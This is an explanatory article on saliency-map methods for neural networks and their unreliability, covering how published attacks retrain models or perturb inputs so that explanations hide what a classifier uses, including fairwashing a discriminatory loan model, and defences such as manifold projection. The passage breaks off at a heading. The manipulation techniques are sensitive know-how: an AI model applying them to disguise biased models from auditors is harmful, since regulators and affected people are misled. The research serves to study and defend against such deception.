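# The unreliability and manipulability of saliency maps for neural networks

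## How saliency maps are computed and what would make one reliable

A saliency map is an array, the same size as a neural network's input, that scores how important each input feature is to one prediction. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually shows the scores as a heatmap. A feature's score is called its attribution, and a saliency method is a procedure for computing attributions. A network makes a prediction through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, whose constants, called weights, are set during training. People want saliency maps because they can't tell why a network classified a particular X-ray as "diseased" by reading millions of weights.

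In medicine, the usual purpose of a saliency map is to check whether a classifier's prediction depends on the diseased tissue or on something incidental, such as a scanner artefact. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) ran such a check on 11 image models and three datasets, two of them chest X-rays. They computed maps by five methods and compared them with regions that experts had outlined. In some cases, a model predicted well although its maps placed almost none of their importance inside the outlined regions.

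Developers also use maps for debugging. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied one to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture made the network treat all atoms of the same type with the same bonds alike. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An auditor checking for bias would hope to use a map in a similar way to catch a model that relies on a person's ethnicity.

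### The methods

Most saliency methods start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the network's output changes as each input feature changes. Write S(x) for the score that the network gives to a class such as "cat" on an input x, and xᵢ for the input's i-th feature. The gradient map gives feature i the score ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this with a linear model, S = w·x + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ measures how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper takes the absolute value of each gradient entry and, for colour images, keeps the largest value among a pixel's three colour channels. Computing the map takes one run of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by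 layer from the output back to the input.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show how this changes the score's meaning with an example of two investments that grow into a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the first investment is $100,000 and the second is $1,000, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

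The functions between a network's layers cause problems for both methods. The most common is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is flat below zero and has a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the network's only feature receives a score of zero.

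Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x̄, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of any signal. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough. DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation, replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the average slope between baseline and input.

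Other methods alter the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which also sets every negative signal to zero on the way back. This gives cleaner pictures, but the signal that reaches the pixels is no longer a true gradient, as the method's inventors pointed out. PatternAttribution, summarized in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), multiplies the weights by learned patterns before the backward pass.

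Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the output score as "relevance" and passes it back toward the input one layer at a time. If neuron i feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it receives a share of j's relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ, its contribution to j. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator of this share to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The z⁺-rule counts only positive weights. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derive such rules from a general scheme in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. For each neuron, they find a root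 point, an input to that neuron's layer at which its relevance is zero, and expand the relevance around it to first order. Different choices of root produce different rules, including the z⁺-rule.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each showing where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, sums the grids weighted by these averages, and applies a ReLU to keep only evidence in favor of the class. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a blurry patch over a region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

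*SmoothGrad* (2017) can be combined with any of these methods. It makes N copies of the input x, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. The result is (1/N) Σ E(x + gₖ), where E is the underlying method and gₖ is the k-th noise sample.

### One small network, three answers

The network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 2 for the input x = (2, 1). The quantity inside the ReLU is positive there, so the gradient is (1, 1). Gradient times input is therefore (2, 1), which sums to 3, one more than the output. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) uses the gradients along the line from the baseline to the input. At the point (2α, α) on this line, the quantity inside the ReLU is 3α − 1, so the gradient is zero for the first third of the line and (1, 1) for the rest. The average gradient is (2/3, 2/3), and multiplying it by the input gives scores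 of (4/3, 2/3), which sum to the output, 2.

This last sum is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Adding the integrals for all features gives the integral of the function's own rate of change along the line, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus that is the difference between its two ends. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts the benefit in terms of meaning: completeness gives the size and sign of a score something to refer to. A score of 4/3 out of 2 assigns two thirds of the output to the first feature. Gradient times input supports no such reading here, because it extends the slope at (2, 1) all the way down to zero and ignores the flat stretch. (The gradient also happens to sum to 2, but only by coincidence.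 At (3, 1) the output is 3 and the gradient is still (1, 1).)

All three results are correct. The gradient measures how fast the output would rise as a feature increases, and it is the same for both features. Gradient times input gives what each feature would contribute if the current slope held everywhere. Integrated gradients divides the actual rise in output from a chosen baseline among the features, so its result depends on that baseline. From (1, 0), where the output is also zero, it gives (1, 1) instead of (4/3, 2/3).

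Completeness also allows more than one map. Montavon and colleagues note that the scores would add up to the output whether one spread it evenly over all pixels or gave all of it to the first pixel.

### Why there is seldom a correct map to compare with

For a linear model without a constant term, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and setting one feature to zero all give the same scores, which makes those scores a good candidate for the correct answer. This agreement does not generally hold for nonlinear models. In the small network above, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1, but setting both to zero lowers it by 2, not 3, so no pair of scores can match all three effects. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the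 model behaves linearly.

The difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a method has to find a score for every feature from a single prediction. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Cedro and Chlebus used, that means 50,176 unknown scores.

Researchers can test a saliency map without knowing the correct one, but each test has a known weakness. One test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may drop only because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Another test, used by Cedro and Chlebus, compares the map with a human outline of the disease, but the network may have found its evidence elsewhere. When an accurate model's map misses the outline, the comparison cannot show whether the model is using something outside the diseased region or the method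 has misreported a model that does use that region. In the dataset of collapsed lungs, the outlines cover on average 1.4% of the image, which makes them hard for a coarse map to match.

Judging maps by eye is worse because, as Ancona and colleagues argue, people favour the map that matches their expectations and so penalise a method that faithfully shows a network using strange evidence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further and argue that the question of which of two maps is correct usually has no well-defined answer, since every method builds in assumptions about what importance means. That seems right for the small network above, where the three maps differ only in what they measure.

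### Three properties to test instead

Researchers have mostly responded by testing for properties that a trustworthy map should have regardless of what the correct scores are. The work since 2017 falls into three groups, each concerned with one such property. For each property, at least one commonly used method lacks it.

Models that behave alike should get similar maps. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a strict form of this requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input must receive identical attributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for the output, so how a network computes that output internally should not matter. The requirement is relevant in practice because two training runs can end at different weights that compute the same function. The gradient always meets it because it is the derivative of the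 function. Methods that use layer-by-layer rules to pass scores back through the network, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), are not guaranteed to meet it.

Nearly identical inputs should get like maps, at least where the prediction also stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues have in mind a doctor who consults the map while making a clinical decision. If a change too small to see can move the highlighted region, the doctor has little reason to trust where it was before. ReLU makes this demand hard to meet. In the small network, the inputs (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51) lie on either side of the kink. The outputs are 0 and 0.01, but the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU,

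softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)),

in which the parameter β sets how sharp the bend is. With β = 1 in place of the ReLU, each entry of the gradient moves only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 between the same two inputs. With β = 100 it moves from 0.27 to 0.73, and as β grows the jump returns.

Different models should generally get different maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that a map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. Similar models may still get similar maps, since two good bird classifiers may well rely on the same feathers. The case for expecting different maps is strongest when the models differ drastically, such as a trained network and one with random weights.

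Passing such tests does not prove that a map is correct. A method that always returned a blank image would give the same map for similar models and similar inputs, and would fail only a test that compared its maps for different models. Wang and colleagues likewise regard axioms in general as necessary and desirable, but perhaps not sufficient, for a useful explanation.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

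All three properties depend on whether maps are alike, so testing them requires a numerical measure of similarity. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the features. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. For example, if one map scores four pixels 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the top two pixels swap ranks and the rank correlation is 0.8. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

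Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps share. It suits a reader who looks only at the brightest spots, but it depends heavily on k. In the four-pixel example, the overlap is zero for k = 1 and complete for k = 2.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is closer to a comparison of pictures. It goes through two images patch by patch and compares average brightness (μ), contrast (σ) and the degree to which light and dark vary together (σ₁₂):

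(2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + c′) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c′))

Here c and c′ are small constants that keep the fraction stable, and the average over all patches is 1 for identical images.

The measures can give very different results for the same pair of maps. If a map consists of thin lines and every line shifts sideways by two pixels, the top-k overlap may fall to zero while a person sees the same drawing. Results can also depend on whether a measure counts the sign of the scores, so Adebayo and colleagues compute rank correlation twice, once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. If every score flips sign, so that evidence for a class becomes equally strong evidence against it, the correlation with the original map is −1 for the signed scores and 1 for the absolute values.

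## Models that predict the same but are explained differently

The images given to a digit classifier can encode black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. The choice doesn't change what the picture shows and need not change any prediction, but *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) showed that it changes the saliency maps produced by several popular methods. Two later groups retrained networks so that their predictions stayed the same but their saliency maps looked more or less however the researchers wanted.

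### Shifting the data

Each neuron in a network's first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and the constant b is its bias. Suppose someone adds the same vector m to every input. Replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

With this correction in every first-layer neuron, all later layers receive the same values as before. The new network therefore produces the same output for x + m as the old one did for x. The gradients are also the same, because only the biases have changed.

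A single neuron with weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = 0 outputs 2 for the input x = (1, 0), and gradient times input gives the map (2, 0). If all data are shifted by m = (−1, −1), the input becomes (0, −1), and changing the bias to 0 − (−3) = 3 keeps the output at 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. But the map becomes (0, −1), so the first feature loses all its credit and the second now counts as evidence against the class. The maps differ by the gradient multiplied by the shift, feature by feature, which here is (−2, −1).

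Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency map should stay the same when a transformation of the input does not affect the model's output. They call this requirement input invariance. Implementation invariance does not cover this case, because the two networks give the same output only when one receives the original input and the other receives its shifted copy.

They tested the requirement on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using two versions of a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other, with corrected biases, took values from −1 to 0. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet (a relative of PatternAttribution) gave identical maps for the two versions. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave different maps. SmoothGrad passed or failed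 depending on the method it averaged.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. A black baseline, filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, passed because it shifted from 0 to −1 with the images. An all-zero baseline failed because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps measured importance against opposite reference images.

The black baseline only works if every pixel shifts by the same amount. In the one-neuron example, let m = (0, 1), which shifts only the second pixel. The input becomes (1, 1), but the lowest value in the data is still 0, so the baseline stays at (0, 0). Integrated gradients now gives (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), so a pixel that was blank in the original image gets a score of 1. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard-shaped shift to MNIST images, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Among the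 attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It takes its reference points from the way pixels vary together across the dataset, which a constant shift does not change.

One can also choose the shift to produce a particular map. If ŝ is the desired map for an image x, setting m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x, feature by feature, makes gradient times input return exactly ŝ. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as ŝ and kept the shift between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline then all produced the cat as the explanation of a digit. They acknowledge that anyone looking at this map would notice the manipulation, but it is less clear how one would detect it in a model for audio or language.

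### Moving the baseline with the data

Integrated gradients has a good defense. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that a temperature should get the same score whether a model reads it in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. They call this property affine scale invariance and prove results about methods that have it. Integrated gradients has it if the baseline is converted in the same way as the input. When the conversion is a shift by m, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, because (x + m) − (x̄ + m) = x − x̄, and the gradients along the shifted line match those along the original one. Moving the baseline to (−1, −1) in the first numerical example restores the map (2, 0). The same argument applies to the checkerboard and the cat.

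Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the MNIST comparison and called it unfair because the black baseline followed the data and the zero baseline did not. Moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map when all pixels shifted equally. Tan reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that such a shift creates an entirely new model. This conflicts with the algebra, which holds for any m as long as every first-layer bias changes by exactly −w·m. A mismatch somewhere in the experiment is the likelier explanation, although Tan's description does not show where.

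Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline that the network cannot determine, and that the meaning of a default such as "all zeros" can change with the preprocessing. They did not find an error in the method itself. Normalizing the data first would undo the shifts they tried but, as they say, not every possible transformation.

The reply also doesn't help anyone choose a baseline. Tan lists black, white, random, blurred and average images among the candidates, and proposes using the input for which the network's prediction is least certain. In Tan's own deletion tests, this baseline scored highest on two small MNIST networks, but Gaussian noise scored slightly better on a larger network trained on colour photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that sometimes no baseline is clearly preferable.

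They also see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A bank explaining a refused loan could pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's score by its distance from the baseline, so age would get exactly zero. But without any tampering, a baseline with the applicant's own gender would also give gender zero in a model that discriminated by gender.

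### Retraining a network to change its maps

The gradient passed the shift test because both networks had the same weights. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the weights. They took three trained image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and continued training them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To the usual penalty for wrong classifications they added a second penalty on the saliency map:

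total loss = classification loss + λ · map loss

The constant λ sets how much weight the map gets. What Heo and colleagues call passive fooling aims to make the map uninformative. One version trains the network to produce a map that highlights the border of the image, whatever the image shows. Another lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third pushes the map's centre of mass away from its original position. Active fooling aims to produce a false map. For this, they made composite images containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and trained the network to swap the maps for the two classes.

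Accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points for the network's top prediction and 1 point for its top five predictions. In the worst case, ResNet50's top-prediction accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.0%. Someone without the original network would have no reason to find such figures suspicious.

Passive fooling worked on more than half of 10,000 test images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, version and target method. The researchers set their own criteria for success, and some were lenient. For the third version, the centre of mass had to move by only a tenth of the image's diagonal. Active fooling was less reliable. When it targeted LRP, it succeeded on about 95% of 200 composite images for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

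Training a network to fool one saliency method often changed the maps produced by other methods too, but to varying degrees. The table covers networks trained so that their maps would highlight the border of the image. It gives the percentage of images on which the maps did so, for each combination of the method used in training and the method used to produce the map afterwards. Heo and colleagues computed all these maps at a late layer of the network.

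| Method in training | Method afterwards | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| LRP | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| LRP | Gradient | 66.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
| Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Grad-CAM | LRP | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |

Comparing several methods would therefore expose some of these networks but not all. Grad-CAM was among the easiest to fool, even though it passes the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. SmoothGrad was harder to fool: getting a convincing false map from it lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points, presumably because Heo and colleagues had to control the gradient at many nearby inputs at once.

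Heo and colleagues tested whether the retrained network had actually come to use different pixels, which would make its new map correct. They deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the output fell, using a DenseNet121 trained to lower the Grad-CAM scores of its highest-ranked pixels. When they followed the original map, the outputs of the original and retrained networks fell almost equally fast. When they followed the new map, both outputs fell more slowly than when pixels were deleted at random. The retrained network apparently still relied on much the same evidence, and its new map ranked that evidence low.

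Deletion creates unnatural images, but they matter less than usual here because the test compares the three deletion orders with each other. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one network and one version of the attack, so it does not rule out changed reasoning in the others.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) builds on this kind of attack. It describes training networks so that their activation maps, which include Grad-CAM maps, highlight the edges of the image. The target map's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, matches the average found earlier for some networks trained with saliency maps as an extra guide.

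### Why there is so much room to manipulate

Heo and colleagues suggested that many decision boundaries can classify the same images about equally well but have very different gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020).

Almost every arrangement of pixel values looks like static. Realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of all images, called the data manifold. If an image has D pixels but realistic images can vary in only d independent ways, d directions lead from any realistic image to other realistic images, and the remaining D − d lead off the manifold. Training and test data determine how the model's output should change along the manifold but not what its slope should be in the other directions, and a gradient map includes those slopes.

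The theorem concerns any classifier g with bounded derivatives and any target map t. It states that another classifier g̃ exists that gives the same output as g everywhere on the manifold, and whose map h satisfies

(1/D) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ d/D

at every point of the manifold. The proof constructs g̃ by leaving the d slopes along the manifold alone and setting the other D − d equal to the target. Those contribute no error. After a rescaling that keeps all scores between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the d remaining slopes contributes at most 1 to the sum, which gives the bound. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if digits varied in, say, 20 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 20/784, or about 0.026.

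The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule. It also shows that implementation invariance offers little protection. The gradient satisfies that axiom, but the axiom does not apply to g and g̃ because they are different functions that agree only where the data lie.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans by gender (1 for men, −1 for women), with weight 0.9, and income, with weight 0.1. The model discriminates heavily against women, and this is visible in the gradient. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income, and gives it weight 0, so the weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0). For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes = 0, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1,000).

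For a woman with an income of 1 (in rescaled units) and taxes of 0.4, gradient times input changes from (−0.9, 0.1, 0) to (−0.9, 400.1, −400). Both maps add up to −0.8. Gender still has a score of −0.9, but that is now about 0.1% of the total when the scores are measured by absolute value, so the model appears to decide on financial grounds. A reader might notice the manipulation because the two large scores nearly cancel, but a chart of absolute values would hide this.

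A proof that some g̃ exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Anders and colleagues searched for one by training image classifiers with penalties for outputs that differed from the original model's and for saliency maps that differed from a target map in the shape of the number 42. They used MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain small greyscale images, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs. The resulting maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target on both training and test images, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single network fooled the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods together.

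### Projecting the map onto the manifold

Anders and colleagues base a defence on the same geometry. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold must have the same slopes along it, so the defence keeps only the part of the saliency map that lies along the manifold. In the loan example, it removes the component of the gradient in the direction (0, 0.4, −1). The original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the manipulated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) both become approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again has by far the largest weight.

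Taxes now have a small positive score even though the original model gave them no weight. That seems an acceptable drawback, because when taxes are a fixed share of income, we can't tell from any applicant's data whether the model uses income or taxes.

On images, the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike and were less noisy than ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues attribute the noise in ordinary maps to the network's slopes in directions off the manifold, which are essentially arbitrary even in a network that hasn't been manipulated. They also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, with much less success.

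The defence is hard to apply because nobody has a formula for the manifold of realistic images. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated the manifold's directions at each image from the most similar training images. CIFAR10 images have too few close neighbours for this, so they trained a second network to learn the manifold, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging, and the defence remains undemonstrated on photographs as large as those Heo and colleagues used.

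### What an auditor can conclude

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for making people believe that an unfair model respects ethical values. Their method searches for a short list of rules that imitates the model's decisions but looks fairer. Retraining can do something similar for saliency maps. Heo and colleagues gave the example of a network that predicted income from census data, whose LRP map gave high scores to race and sex. They retrained the network so that its map gave those two features no importance, with essentially the same accuracy. A regulator who received only the retrained network and its maps could not compare them with the originals.

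Black-box explanation methods have the same problem. LIME and SHAP score features by querying a model on altered copies of an input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes a classifier that detects these copies because they are unrealistic, makes fair predictions on them, and makes discriminatory predictions about real people.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that no explanation computed after training can certify that a model is fair. This is a sound warning to auditors, but they also describe the result of Anders and colleagues as an impossibility proof for such methods in general. The theorem covers only three methods, and its construction does not work on the projected map, which is also computed after training.

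An auditor who can query the model may not need a saliency map. In the loan example, changing only the woman's gender to male raises the score from −0.8 to 1.0 in both the honest and the disguised model. The altered applicant still pays 40% in tax, so the input stays on the data manifold.

Detection is harder with less access. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) looks for misleading rule lists and similar stand-ins for a model by checking whether they imitate it better for some groups of people than for others. But any imperfect imitation will show some difference, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from such work that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

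Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report the most encouraging results so far. Their measure, AXE, takes the feature ranked highest in the explanation of a person's prediction and finds the people in the dataset most similar to that person in that feature alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that person. Because AXE uses only real data points, the model's behaviour off the data manifold cannot affect the result.

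AXE was tested on ten models trained on credit or crime data and built to hide their use of race or gender from LIME or SHAP. In all ten cases, it scored the correct explanation, which named race or gender, above those naming a decoy feature. For one credit model, the correct explanation scored 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. Two older measures, based on how the output changes when feature values are changed, got half of the cases wrong between them.

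The test conditions were favourable to AXE. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with a single important feature, and all the models made yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. A decoy feature that closely tracked race or gender would presumably score almost as well as the feature the model used. A single pixel of a photograph predicts far less than a person's gender did in this test. AXE also requires the dataset and the model's predictions for it, which an auditor who sees only explanations does not have.

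## Small changes to an image that redraw its map

An attacker who can't change a model may still be able to alter the images it receives. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that changes too small to see can make a saliency map highlight a different part of an image while the predicted class stays the same. One of their concerns was that this could mislead a doctor who uses the map of a malignant scan to decide where to take a biopsy.

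### Disturbing a map

Write I(x) for the map of an image x, and δ for a perturbation, a small change added to the image. Ghorbani and colleagues look for the δ that makes

D(I(x), I(x + δ))

as large as possible, where D measures how much the map has changed. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε, and the network must still predict the same class.

They define D in three ways, depending on whether the attacker wants to lower the total score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or raise the total score inside a chosen region. In each case, the search moves every pixel value up or down by 0.5, whichever increases D, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats this 300 times. It then looks at the images from all the steps and, among those the network still classifies as before, keeps the one with the largest D.

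The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had classified correctly. The maps came from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Even random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 (ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255) changed the maps so much that, for all three methods, the top 1,000 pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average.

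That figure overstates the visible change, because a thousand pixels are only about 2% of such an image. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise disturbed local patches without changing the map's overall shape much. The directed searches changed the maps far more, and the search that moved the centre of mass changed them most visibly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

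There is no average result for raising the saliency of a chosen region, because someone has to pick the region in each picture. In one example, the network correctly recognizes a trailer truck. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 moves the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, again for all three methods.

Influence functions, which score training images rather than pixels by their effect on a prediction, were similarly fragile. After a perturbation of the same size, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

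### Dictating a map

Dombrowski and colleagues made the map match a picture of their choice. In one case, the map of a photograph became a line of text announcing that the explanation was manipulated. For a target map t, they search for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h gives the map and g gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps every output close to its original value, not just the winning one, and γ sets the balance between the two.

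Reducing this sum by gradient descent requires calculating how the map changes as each pixel changes. The map is already a gradient, so this calculation requires a second derivative. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero on each piece and gives the search no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus during the search, usually raising β from 10 to 100 as it proceeds, and then test the finished image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same substitution.

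Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that each one's map, computed for the image classifier VGG-16, would match the map of another random photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, including the gradient and guided backpropagation, which had passed Kindermans and colleagues' shift test. No classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. Results were comparable for three other architectures.

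### Why the gradient turns so easily

Both groups trace the problem to curvature. The Hessian H of a score S is the table of its second derivatives, so its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. For a small perturbation,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ.

In a linear model H is zero and the gradient map can't change. The simplest model in which it can is S = g(w·x), a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve g. Each entry of its gradient changes, relative to its own size, by

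(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

An attacker makes w·δ as large as possible by moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weight vector has length 1 and its n entries are equal in size, that sum is √n. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528. The same limit per value therefore lets the attacker change w·δ about seven times as much on the larger image. Random changes mostly cancel out, so w·δ is typically about ε at either size. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb than ImageNet maps, although they also used a different network for CIFAR-10.

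This calculation does not fully explain a redrawn map. Every feature's score changes by the same proportion, so the features keep their order. The perturbation is also the one that changes the prediction most, a limitation that Ghorbani and colleagues point out. They show that in a two-layer network, the direction that changes the map most can differ from the one that changes the prediction most.

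The function f = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how a small change to the input can change the order of importance. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give the output 1.00, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the importance from x₁ to x₂. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives the same scores, because the line from the baseline to each point stays on one side of the kink.

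Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the inputs that share one output form a surface of equal output, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1, this surface is two straight edges that meet at the corner (1, 1), where the gradient swings by 90 degrees. An attacker who wants to preserve the output has to stay on the surface and look for places where it bends sharply. For a network with softplus functions, they prove that

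‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

for two nearby points p and q on the surface. Here h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two images. The result also requires that the gradient not come too close to zero.

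If softplus with β = 1 replaces ReLU in the example, the first component of the gradient is about 0.502 at one point and 0.498 at the other. With β = 1000, the values are about 1 and 0, almost the same as with ReLU. The bound guarantees stable maps when β is small, but it does not prove that a network with a large β is fragile. The evidence for that comes from the attacks.

### Smoothing the map

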